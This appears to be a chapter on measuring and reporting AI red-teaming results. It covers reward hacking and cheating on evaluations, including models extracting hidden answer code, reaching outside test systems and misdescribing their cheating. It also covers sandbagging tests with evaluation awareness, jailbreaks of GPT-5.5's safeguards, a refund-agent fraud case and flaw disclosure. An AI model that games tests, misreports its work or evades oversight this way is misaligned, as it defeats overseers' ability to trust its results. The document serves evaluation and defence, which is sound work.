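According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. Published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 per cent for an established method. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and submitted the most promising one to the judge, while the established method generated only one. A request with a 1 per cent chance of success per response has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the success rate for single responses stayed near 20 per cent under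 most settings, which suggests that the extra responses accounted for most of the new method's apparent advantage.

They also sent one Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, without a jailbreak, and sampled 50 responses to each. The model complied at least once with 83 per cent of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the other study had scored 88 per cent on the same model, though with a different judge.

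A retailer choosing between two agents can easily make the same mistake. One supplier says that 3 per cent of fraudulent e-mails fool its agent, and another says that 30 per cent of fraudsters fool its agent within 20 e-mails. The second agent is probably safer, even though its figure is ten times as high. If each e-mail to the first agent succeeds or fails independently, about 46 per cent of fraudsters would fool it within 20 e-mails.

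Even when the quantities match, the requests may be poor tests of safety, in which case a high success rate is not evidence that the model is unsafe. The 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues thought that only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly lead a model to break OpenAI's policy if it complied.

The judge may also make different errors on different systems. Suppose two systems each actually fail half the time, and a judge is 80 per cent accurate on both. It could still report a failure rate of 46 per cent for the first and 60 per cent for the second, if it tends to miss harm in the first and flag safe responses as harmful in the second. Something similar happened with Claude 2.1, when automated judges often mistook its distinctive way of responding safely for harm. The remedy is to measure the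 judge's errors separately for each system and each type of attack.

### Gray Swan's cheating tracker

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, which helped run the 2025 agent competition, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One benchmark in the tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

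OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored lowest of the 20 models, at 0.8 per cent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 per cent. Grok 4.7 scored 50.9 per cent and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent.

This is a better basis for comparison than most published success rates. Every model gets the same scenarios and the same scoring rule, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. The gap between Astra and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be luck, but small gaps could be. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, and Gemini 4 Neon's score is also uncertain, so a buyer should not make much of Opus 5.5's lead over it. The same applies to Astra's lead over its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, at 1.1 per cent.

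The average can also mislead. An agent that always cheats in one of 25 scenarios and never in the others scores 4 per cent, as does one that cheats 4 per cent of the time in every scenario. A buyer whose work resembles the one bad scenario should avoid the first agent, but other buyers might prefer it. Faisal says that Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which are more useful for this purpose than the ranking.

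The meaning of each percentage also depends on its unit. Faisal writes that Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of scenarios, but there were only 25 scenarios, so the smallest share above zero would be 4 per cent. Elsewhere in the tracker, the scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break within one attempt, while the 94.3 per cent that Faisal quotes for prompt injection against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL covers 15 attempts.

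Scores also depend on what counts as cheating. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some people would call that carelessness rather than cheating. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) shows how much can depend on the wording of the instructions. OpenAI's Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games when asked to demonstrate its ability at chess. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning, it used the engine in none of 5 games and lost them all. This was a small experiment on one task, but it suggests that some measured cheating comes from ambiguous instructions.

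Faisal reports that Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but the company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. A buyer can reasonably use the tracker to rule out the lowest-ranked models, then test the rest on its own tasks.

### Harness and budget

A score also depends on the harness and on how much work the model may do, which testers often limit in tokens. OpenAI cites AISI's tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model tries to break into. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the highest limit, so the result is a lower bound on what the model can do.

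AISI sometimes chooses a low token budget. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes a set of shorter hacking tasks capped at 2.5 million tokens, which keeps results comparable from one year to the next. AISI says the cap understates what models can do. Without it, though, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a limit to what they can do. A capped score can therefore show how fast models are improving, but a bank that wants to know whether a model could break into its network needs an uncapped score.

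Long tests are expensive, so testers often run few of them. In AISI's ranges, a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step network attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for these success rates are about 26 to 88 per cent and 7 to 65 per cent, so these attempts alone do not establish which model was better at the task.

Small features of a harness can matter a great deal. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's own ranges when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session while keeping the relevant information. Attackers can improve a harness too. OpenAI says AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking, then built a harness that applied it to all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied. A test that relied on typed prompts might have missed how serious the weakness was.

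OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success. Suppose a fraudulent e-mail costs 10 cents to generate, has a 0.1 per cent chance of working and brings in $300 if it does. Each success would cost $100 on average, so the fraud would be profitable despite its low success rate. The retailer should also check when its simulated fraudsters succeed. If most successes come at the eighteenth or nineteenth e-mail, more fraudsters would probably succeed if the limit were higher than 20.

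### Checking that the score is valid

Some apparent successes come from reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by exploiting the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. OpenAI reports that METR's tests first gave GPT-5.4 a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of its successes came from reward hacking, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

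The adjustment was even larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, its usual practice, the time horizon was about 11 hours. When it discarded the runs with cheating, the time horizon was 71 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 13 to 11,400, and when it counted them as successes, it was more than 270 hours. METR considered none of these numbers robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

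Finding cheating takes time. METR runs each task six times, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

A model's own account of its behaviour is not reliable evidence. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), every model tested tried to cheat on hacking tasks at least sometimes. When AISI asked about the cheating afterwards, the models' answers described it as wrong less than half the time, and their reasoning traces often did not mention it. AISI's automated monitor also missed some cases, so its counts are lower bounds.

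Telling models not to cheat reduces cheating but does not eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. The models passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Strict instructions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more under at least one of the stricter prompts.

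The retailer can have this problem even if its agent behaves perfectly. An automated attacker rewarded whenever the judge reports a success may learn to write e-mails that confuse the judge. The retailer can prevent this by checking the payment log.

Refusals distort results in the other direction. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and completes 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30 per cent if refusals count as failures and 50 per cent if testers leave them out. Neither figure is a sound estimate of its ability, because the refused tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest. A report should give the number of tasks completed, failed and refused.

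Contamination means that the model has seen the tasks or answers in its training data, or looks them up during the test. OpenAI advises evaluators to use private or new tasks and to check whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it.

Broken tasks can make a system look worse or better than it is. AISI once misconfigured a hacking task, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own test systems. If the refund agent's test copy cannot reach the order records, it will pay nobody and look secure, so the testers should first confirm that it pays a legitimate request.

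A model's awareness of being tested is the hardest problem to rule out. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by giving it reason to believe that high scores might lead its developers to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. GPT-5.5 still answered almost everything correctly. But its reasoning traces showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52 per cent of these samples, and in none of the comparison cases. The result shows that the model did not underperform in this test, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do if it believed the stakes were real.

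METR took some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A very low cheating score, such as GPT-6.2 Astra's, could in principle result from better training or from the model learning to avoid detection. Better training is the simpler explanation, but the score alone cannot show which is correct.

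### What a report should disclose

Developers already have most of the information readers need. Kaur reviewed nine public documents on advanced models and found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator. None of the documents gave enough information to correct for clustering. The model card for Claude 2, for example, says 4 of 328 prompts produced a response worse than a refusal. But Anthropic had generated five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than a refusal, so readers cannot calculate how often a user would receive one.

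The table combines the main items from Kaur's reporting template and OpenAI's list, with invented results for the refund agent. Testers can disclose everything in the table without revealing the wording of successful attacks.

| What to disclose | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| The claim | A customer with one genuine order, the published policy and 20 e-mails has less than a 2 per cent chance of redirecting a refund |
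| The system | The version frozen on 2 November, with its tools, mail filter and payment monitor switched on |
| The attackers | Two fraud specialists for three days, then an automated attacker that varied 30 of their attacks, with the instructions attached |
| The budget | Up to 20 e-mails for each fraudster, and the computing cost |
| The unit and exact counts | 0 of 300 simulated fraudsters succeeded |
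| Links between attempts | 30 families of ten, with an assumed correlation of 0.1 |
| The upper 95 per cent bound | 1.0 per cent if the fraudsters were independent, about 1.9 per cent with the assumed correlation |
| The judge and its errors | The payment log decided every case, and a reviewer read 100 failed attempts |
| The positive control | The specialists exploited a planted fault in 9 of 10 campaigns |
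| Validity checks | The agent paid honest customers, and 12 of 300 reasoning traces mentioned a possible test |
| Limits | No attacks in languages other than English, and no fraudsters who share tricks |
| Terms | The retailer paid for the test and could comment on the report but not change it |

With these details, a reader can see that the result is fragile, because the claim holds only if the correlation within each family is below about 0.11. If that seems optimistic, the retailer needs to test more kinds of attack, because adding e-mails to the same 30 families would barely lower the bound.

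## Getting findings fixed

Suppose that during the two-week test, a tester told the refund agent that the card used for an order had been cancelled, and the agent sent $300 to a new card that was not authorised on the account. The retailer now knows about the fault, but the test was worth paying for only if someone fixes it.

### One fault, from report to closure

An engineer who did not find the fault should first try to reproduce it. The engineer sends the same e-mail to the frozen copy 20 times, and the agent pays the new card 7 times. Repeated attempts are needed because the agent does not always respond in the same way. If the e-mail worked only 5 per cent of the time, all 20 attempts would have about a 36 per cent chance of failing, and the engineer might wrongly dismiss the report. Changing one detail at a time then helps to find the cause. Here, the payment system checks that a card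 is valid but not that it is authorised for the account, so the agent's judgement is the only protection.

The retailer then grades the fault's severity. If all 500 fraudsters it expects each month sent this e-mail once, about 175 would succeed, costing the retailer $52,500. That is serious enough to act on the same day.

Grading findings is harder when the people who would have to fix them also set the grade. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026), Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing non-profit FAR.AI, complain that developers grade jailbreaks of their own models against criteria they often keep secret, and that a low grade protects a developer's reputation. They welcome a severity scale for hacking jailbreaks that Anthropic had recently published with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others,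 and they want other developers to join the work. At the retailer, the tester and the engineer could each propose a grade, and the head of risk could settle any disagreement.

One named person should be responsible for the repair, with a deadline and the authority to change the faulty part. The retailer gives the job to its head of payments. It also tells the model's developer how readily the model acted on the e-mail. Kalkar and colleagues recommend dividing findings this way, so that each company receives those about its own system but not the other's confidential information.

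The head of payments can choose between several fixes:

| Possible fix | What it would stop | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent never to change a refund's destination | Most e-mails like this one | A more persuasive e-mail may still work |
| Filter out e-mails that mention a new card | Frauds with familiar wording | It misses new wording and delays honest customers |
| Make the payment system reject any destination the account does not authorise | Every refund to an unauthorised destination, whatever the agent decides | Customers whose cards have expired need another way to get their money |
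| Send every change of destination to a clerk | Frauds the clerk recognises | It costs $3,000 a month, and a busy clerk may approve changes without reading them |

The payment check is the best permanent fix because it works even when somebody fools the model. Customers with expired cards can add a new card on the website after proving who they are. A clerk approves each change of destination until the check is ready.

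Someone other than the person who wrote the fix should then retest the version that customers will use. The tester sends the original e-mail another 20 times, and it fails every time. Without a fix, 20 straight failures would occur in only about one in 5,500 sets of 20 attempts. But this result is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 14 per cent, so the tester also sends unauthorised destinations directly to the payment system to confirm that it rejects them. Finally, the tester checks that honest customers still get their refunds, because a payment system that rejected everyone would also pass the fraud test. Kalkar and colleagues propose a verification scheme in which the company would document and justify its fixes, and the outside verifier would retest them and look for related faults that the fixes introduced.

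The tester also searches for variants of the attack. The new check may cover bank cards but not gift cards, bank transfers or store credit, and another of the retailer's programs may use the same payment system. If the engineers had only taught the agent to distrust stories about cancelled cards, a story about a stolen wallet might still work.

The original e-mail and its variants then become a permanent test, which the retailer runs several times whenever the model, instructions, tools or returns policy changes. The retailer should ask the developer for notice of model updates, because an update can bring back a fault even if the retailer has changed nothing. It should also withhold a few variants from the engineers, so that they fix the cause and not just the wording they have seen.

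Some risk will remain. A fraudster who takes over a customer's account could add a card to it and then ask for a refund. Suppose the retailer expects two such frauds a month, costing $600, and decides they do not justify paying $3,000 for a clerk. A named executive should record the decision, the reason for it and when to reconsider it, for instance on 1 March or once monthly losses exceed $1,500. Otherwise, the next team will not know whether the company accepted the risk or forgot about it.

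### GPT-5.5 and the missing retest

The retest is easy to skip when a launch is close. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI considered the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. To keep ordinary users from getting the model's most dangerous help, OpenAI trained it to refuse some requests, ran an automated monitor that could block answers, and could restrict or ban suspicious accounts.

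AISI's experts took six hours to develop their universal jailbreak for these safeguards, and it also worked in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. According to OpenAI's system card, the company then made several updates to the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final set-up because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided.

OpenAI had other evidence that the updates worked. The launch version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from separate campaigns in which outside experts attacked the safeguards. This suggests that OpenAI had stopped a set of known attacks, but another attempt by AISI would have been stronger evidence, because a skilled attacker adapts to new safeguards. OpenAI also did not say whether the attacks it retested included AISI's jailbreak.

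Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. It acknowledged that the updated safeguards might be robust, and that monitoring and account bans provided extra protection. Its main objection was that AISI could not check the fix and OpenAI had no obligation to wait until it could.

That objection is sound even if the configuration problem was an innocent mistake. Testers can often catch such mistakes within minutes by sending a few requests that the safeguards should clearly block. The developer can then supply a corrected version, if the schedule leaves time to test it. OpenAI could have postponed the release or limited the model to vetted users until AISI finished. Either choice would have delayed legitimate users, including those who use the model to find and fix security flaws. But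 AISI had needed only six hours to defeat the earlier safeguards, so a delay of a few days would probably have been worthwhile.

### Fixes to ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI's work with the same institute a year earlier went better. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. AISI tested a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI tested it again. The two teams met about once a week.

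AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, which led to several kinds of fixes. OpenAI's engineers changed the parts of the product where testers could get harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. The company also corrected how it enforced some policies and trained its classifiers (programs that flag dangerous content) on specific weaknesses. It then tested its monitoring against a set of the universal jailbreaks that AISI had found.

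According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. AISI could still find universal jailbreaks at the end, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI had switched off account bans for AISI, and an ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before finishing.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, looked for more conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and found two in July 2025. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent could access in that session, and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But when it combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent, the combination worked about half the time. A team that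 closed the report after the first assessment would have left a serious weakness in the product. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

This is mostly OpenAI's own account, and the company does not say whether CAISI tested the one-day repair. NIST, which houses CAISI, confirmed that the two institutes' work led to concrete security improvements at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Jailbreaks are harder to fix than software flaws because a jailbreak may have thousands of variants, while engineers can often fix a software flaw by correcting a particular piece of code. But the bio-safeguard work also dealt with jailbreaks, and AISI retested those safeguards repeatedly. One likely reason is that OpenAI set up the work as a continuing collaboration that did not depend on any single launch, so testers could repeat a failed test the following week.

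### How often companies respond in public

In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Casper, Singh, Kamachee and Raedler tried to find out what usually happens to a finding, which a few well-known cases cannot show. They identified 1,120 distinct findings in 449 reports on advanced models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026.

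Only a minority of these findings were complaints that a company could act on. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. The researchers then looked for a specific and proportionate public response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had documented and explicitly attributed to the finding. They found none for 154 of the 179 findings (86 per cent).

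Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings and took binding action on only one of those.

The study recorded no response to 86 per cent of serious findings. That figure would include any fault that a developer fixed quietly, or fixed publicly without crediting the evaluator. On these figures alone, companies could have acted on anywhere from 14 per cent of the findings to nearly all of them. Developers sometimes have good reasons for silence, since a detailed announcement might help attackers looking for a similar weakness. The study also cannot include findings that evaluators never published, perhaps because a contract prevented it.

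A public response does not prove that a repair works either. OpenAI publicly linked its GPT-5.5 updates to AISI's jailbreak, but AISI could not confirm that the updates worked. The study therefore measures how much outsiders can verify, which is very little. That is a serious problem in itself, because customers and lawmakers cannot tell whether a developer quietly repaired a flaw or left it in place.

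Casper and colleagues compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that formal procedures like those in other industries could make AI companies respond more consistently to findings. The procedures would cover evaluators' access, the company's response, the repair, its verification and later follow-up. In the United States, for example, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to act on its recommendations. The Department of Transportation must still reply formally to those addressed to it, and the Board publishes its opinion of whether each reply is acceptable. An AI evaluator could keep a similar public record even without the power to block a launch.

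Developers can publish their responses without a law requiring it, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss when it listed which of its reviewers' recommendations it had adopted. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) points out that public recommendations and responses are more useful alongside a detailed report, because readers can then judge whether the company's actions address the problem. To reveal little to attackers, the public entry for a dangerous jailbreak could give only the date it was reported, its severity, the status of the fix and who retested it.

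### Reporting a fault without an invitation

Unlike contracted testers, researchers who find flaws in AI models on their own may not know whom to tell. At a 2024 workshop reported by Stanford HAI, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that his earlier work as a penetration tester had rules about whom to inform and when, but that he had no equivalent procedure for AI. If he found a flaw in a model that hundreds of companies had built into their products, it was unclear whether to contact the developer, those companies or both.

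Many companies have no suitable channel for reporting AI flaws. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 companies that build products with substantial AI capabilities. They found that 36 per cent had no way for outsiders to report a vulnerability, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI risks. Among the policies that addressed AI flaws, 71 per cent included prompt injection in their scope, 27 per cent included jailbreaking and 17 per cent included hallucination (confident false statements by a model). The sample excluded companies that merely install a chatbot, so the findings don't cover businesses like the retailer.

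An e-mail address for reports may not be enough to get a finding fixed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, now SpaceXAI, with redacted evidence that its model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google excludes jailbreaks from its vulnerability programme, saying they need long-term work across several disciplines, and asks users to report bad answers inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this and found they could complain about an answer but not describe the method that produced it. They also dispute Google's reason, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

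Fear of lawsuits has been suggested as one possible reason companies don't respond to reports. Acknowledging a report creates a record that an injured person could later use to show negligence. This is plausible, but an overworked safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

### Safe harbour

Researchers also risk punishment for looking for flaws. To show that a safeguard fails, they usually have to make the model produce something its terms of use prohibit. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024) that AI companies were discouraging safety research by implicitly threatening to ban people who exposed flaws.

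A legal safe harbour is a promise not to pursue researchers who test in good faith and follow published rules. American security researchers have some protection from criminal charges. In 2022 the Justice Department said it would stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main federal anti-hacking law, CyberScoop reported. Protection is less clear for people who test a chatbot for racial bias or advice on self-harm. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the 2024 workshop that the law needed to cover such non-security research explicitly.

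In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for companies, launched a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies can adopt its wording, which is cheaper and clearer than each writing their own. But the safe harbour binds only the companies that adopt it, so researchers could still face legal action from prosecutors or from other companies whose systems they touch.

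Companies may worry that criminals will pose as researchers, but clear rules reduce this problem. The retailer could allow outsiders to test the refund agent with their own accounts and orders, provided they stop after one successful refund, return the money and report the fault within two days. These rules would not protect a fraudster who kept the money.

### Bounties and secrecy

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer payments, called bounties, to people who report jailbreaks that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In September 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI said bounty programmes could be useful in the same way as disclosure programmes for ordinary software flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also published principles for running the programmes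 and, according to Professional Security, advised that companies without the right foundations may mishandle reports. For example, if a retailer opens a bounty before its staff have time to reproduce the faults, reports will go unread.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave mainly criticise the two weapons bounties for their secrecy. Researchers have to gain admission and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms bar them from revealing any jailbreak without the company's express consent, even one it has fixed. OpenAI's terms make all prompts, answers, findings and communications confidential. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

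The case for some secrecy is strong, since publishing a working jailbreak for weapons advice could get people killed. Permanent secrecy about a jailbreak that no longer works is much harder to justify. In conventional computer security, researchers usually agree to wait a few months while the company fixes the flaw, and can privately warn others in the meantime. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI developers to adopt similar limits, and to keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential while letting researchers describe their work in general terms.

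Anthropic already does something close to this for hacking. Within days of Claude Fable 5's launch, the US government reportedly suspended access to the model over a hacking jailbreak. Anthropic then opened a reporting programme that anyone can use without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers can tell other affected developers, and can publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing, which may discourage people who do this work for a living. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure, on the grounds that Anthropic kept stricter rules for weapons jailbreaks.

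### One form, many recipients

Jailbreaks often work on several companies' models, as the 2025 agent competition found, so a report to one company can leave the others exposed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors, treated this as a central concern. As Longpre and Appel summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, the paper proposed safe harbour, bounties that cover more than security, a standard flaw report, and a Disclosure Coordination Center to send each report to everyone who might need to act.

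The standard report would identify the system and the time of the test, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, list the policies it violates, and include tags to help the recipient set priorities. If the flaw is a type of bad answer, the report should also include how often it appears in response to relevant prompts. For the refund agent, recording that 7 of 20 identical e-mails triggered the flaw would be far more useful than a screenshot of one payment.

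Part of this proposal now exists. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including AI developers. Only 3 of the systems accepted anonymous reports. One form had 7 fields and another had 53, yet most lacked standard fields for details developers need, such as the model version and whether the person used it through a website or another company's product.

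The group then built its own open-source form. It first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody malicious could use it and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. In the last case, possessing the evidence may be a crime, so the form does not accept the report and directs the researcher to the proper authorities. Other reports have six required fields and up to 30 in all. The researcher can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases at once.

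Several organisations that advised on the form have committed to connecting their systems to it. One route from the form leads to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated repairs to software flaws since 1988. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the form increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. They consulted mainly North American and European organisations. Submitting the form also does not file the incident reports that some laws require.

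FLARE-AI also lacks some functions of a coordination centre. It does not store reports by default, because a central collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers, so nobody uses it to check that every recipient has acted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks on a common scale, notify all affected developers and governments, and set a limited period for repairs before the researcher could publish. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models, which would supply much of the evidence that the Belfer Center could not find. The clearinghouse would need excellent security and the developers' cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its members to share information about jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking it to disclose how much the members do so.

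## How red-teaming differs from government testing standards

FLARE-AI's form gives fault reports a common layout, but researchers can still look for faults however they like. A testing standard also sets the procedure before anyone tests a particular product, so that two competent laboratories should get roughly the same result. This helps buyers compare products, but testers lose the freedom to follow a promising lead, which is the main strength of red-teaming.

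### What a testing standard contains

A standards body writing a test for AI agents that can send customers refunds first has to define the scope, meaning which systems the standard covers and which of their properties. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, gives an example of a scope that is too narrow, in which an organisation equates the security of a system with the security of its model and so learns nothing about the infrastructure around it. A refund standard with that scope could pass an agent whose payment system accepts any card.

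A standard's requirements state what a system must or must not do, for example that it must never send a refund to a destination the account does not authorise. Standards writers generally use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A company can still claim to comply if it ignores a recommendation, but not if its product fails a requirement.

The method describes the check for each requirement in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. For refund agents, it might specify 1,000 e-mails, the number of times to send each one, and the payment records used to judge whether an attempt succeeded.

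Acceptance criteria determine whether the results are a pass or a fail. China's cybersecurity standards committee set such criteria in its 2024 security requirements for generative AI services. At least 90 per cent of a sample of a model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The last limit prevents a model that refuses everything from passing.

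A standard, or a companion to it, may also specify who is competent to run the test. An accreditation body can then inspect laboratories and approve those that meet the rules. The last step is a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the requirements. Depending on the rules, the product's maker, a customer or an independent certifier carries it out.

NIST's outline separates four terms that people often confuse. Evaluation covers any documented way of judging how far something meets a set of criteria. Verification is checking whether a system matches its specification, and validation is checking whether it suits its intended use. If the retailer's specification requires the refund agent to reject expired cards and the agent does so, it passes verification, but it may still fail validation because many honest customers have expired cards. Testing is one method of evaluation,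 which NIST defines narrowly as measuring specified characteristics by a specified, repeatable procedure.

By that definition, a fraud specialist who rewrites each e-mail after reading the refund agent's last reply is evaluating the agent but not testing it. NIST notes that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with each other and with the term's use in other fields, and it wants the eventual standard to avoid these inconsistencies.

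### What companies have to follow

Whether a document is called a "framework", "guide" or "standard" does not reliably show whether a company must follow it. A standard is binding if a law or contract requires it. American car makers, for example, must meet federal crash-test standards. The retailer could make a refund standard binding on its supplier by writing it into their contract.

Most standards are voluntary when published, though some become binding later. ISO and IEC, which jointly write international AI standards, remind reviewers in a 2025 draft on AI testing that national regulations may come to refer to such documents. A company can ignore a voluntary standard without breaking any rule, but if it claims to conform, it must meet every requirement that applies to it.

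Guidance is advice, so no one passes or fails it. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for dealing with AI agents that act outside their instructions during training or testing. One is to check and strengthen containment before restarting the agent. US agencies now call the most advanced AI "super intelligence" (SI) and have renamed CAISI, the government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

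Government institutes also run tests at their own discretion, choosing the model, the question and the method, and negotiating access with the developer. Such a test may be more demanding than any standard, but the next developer to be tested cannot look up the requirements in advance.

### NIST's frameworks and drafts

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. At the retailer, governing would include naming the executive responsible for the refund agent, and mapping would include listing the people the agent could harm. Testers would measure how often the agent pays fraudsters, and managers would decide whether to keep the clerk. The framework recommends that independent assessors, or internal experts who did not build the system, take part in regular assessments. It sets no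 pass mark, because each organisation decides how much risk to accept. In July 2025 the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework.

NIST's generative AI profile, from July 2024, applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. It covers 12 risks, including false statements, leaks of private data and help with weapons, and suggests more than 200 actions, including red-teaming. The profile describes red-teaming by members of the public, by experts, by a mixture of both, and by people and AI working together. It also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before basing decisions on them.

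The profile dates from the period when President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied. The order defined AI red-teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and told NIST to write guidelines for it. In July 2024 NIST released draft guidelines on managing the misuse of powerful models, along with free software for measuring how some attacks degrade a system's performance. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its definition is no longer in force.

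NIST has since produced more guidance on measurement than on attack. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft, AI 800-2, on how to run fixed sets of questions and report the results. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and other institutes were still citing the draft in July. A companion NIST report, published in February 2026, describes statistical models that estimate how difficult each question is and how uncertain the overall score is. Princeton University researchers urged NIST to treat reliability as a main objective alongside accuracy. If the refund agent decides 95 per cent of e-mails correctly in every test but gets a different 5 per cent wrong each time, its accuracy looks stable. However, a fraudster whose e-mail is refused may succeed by sending it again.

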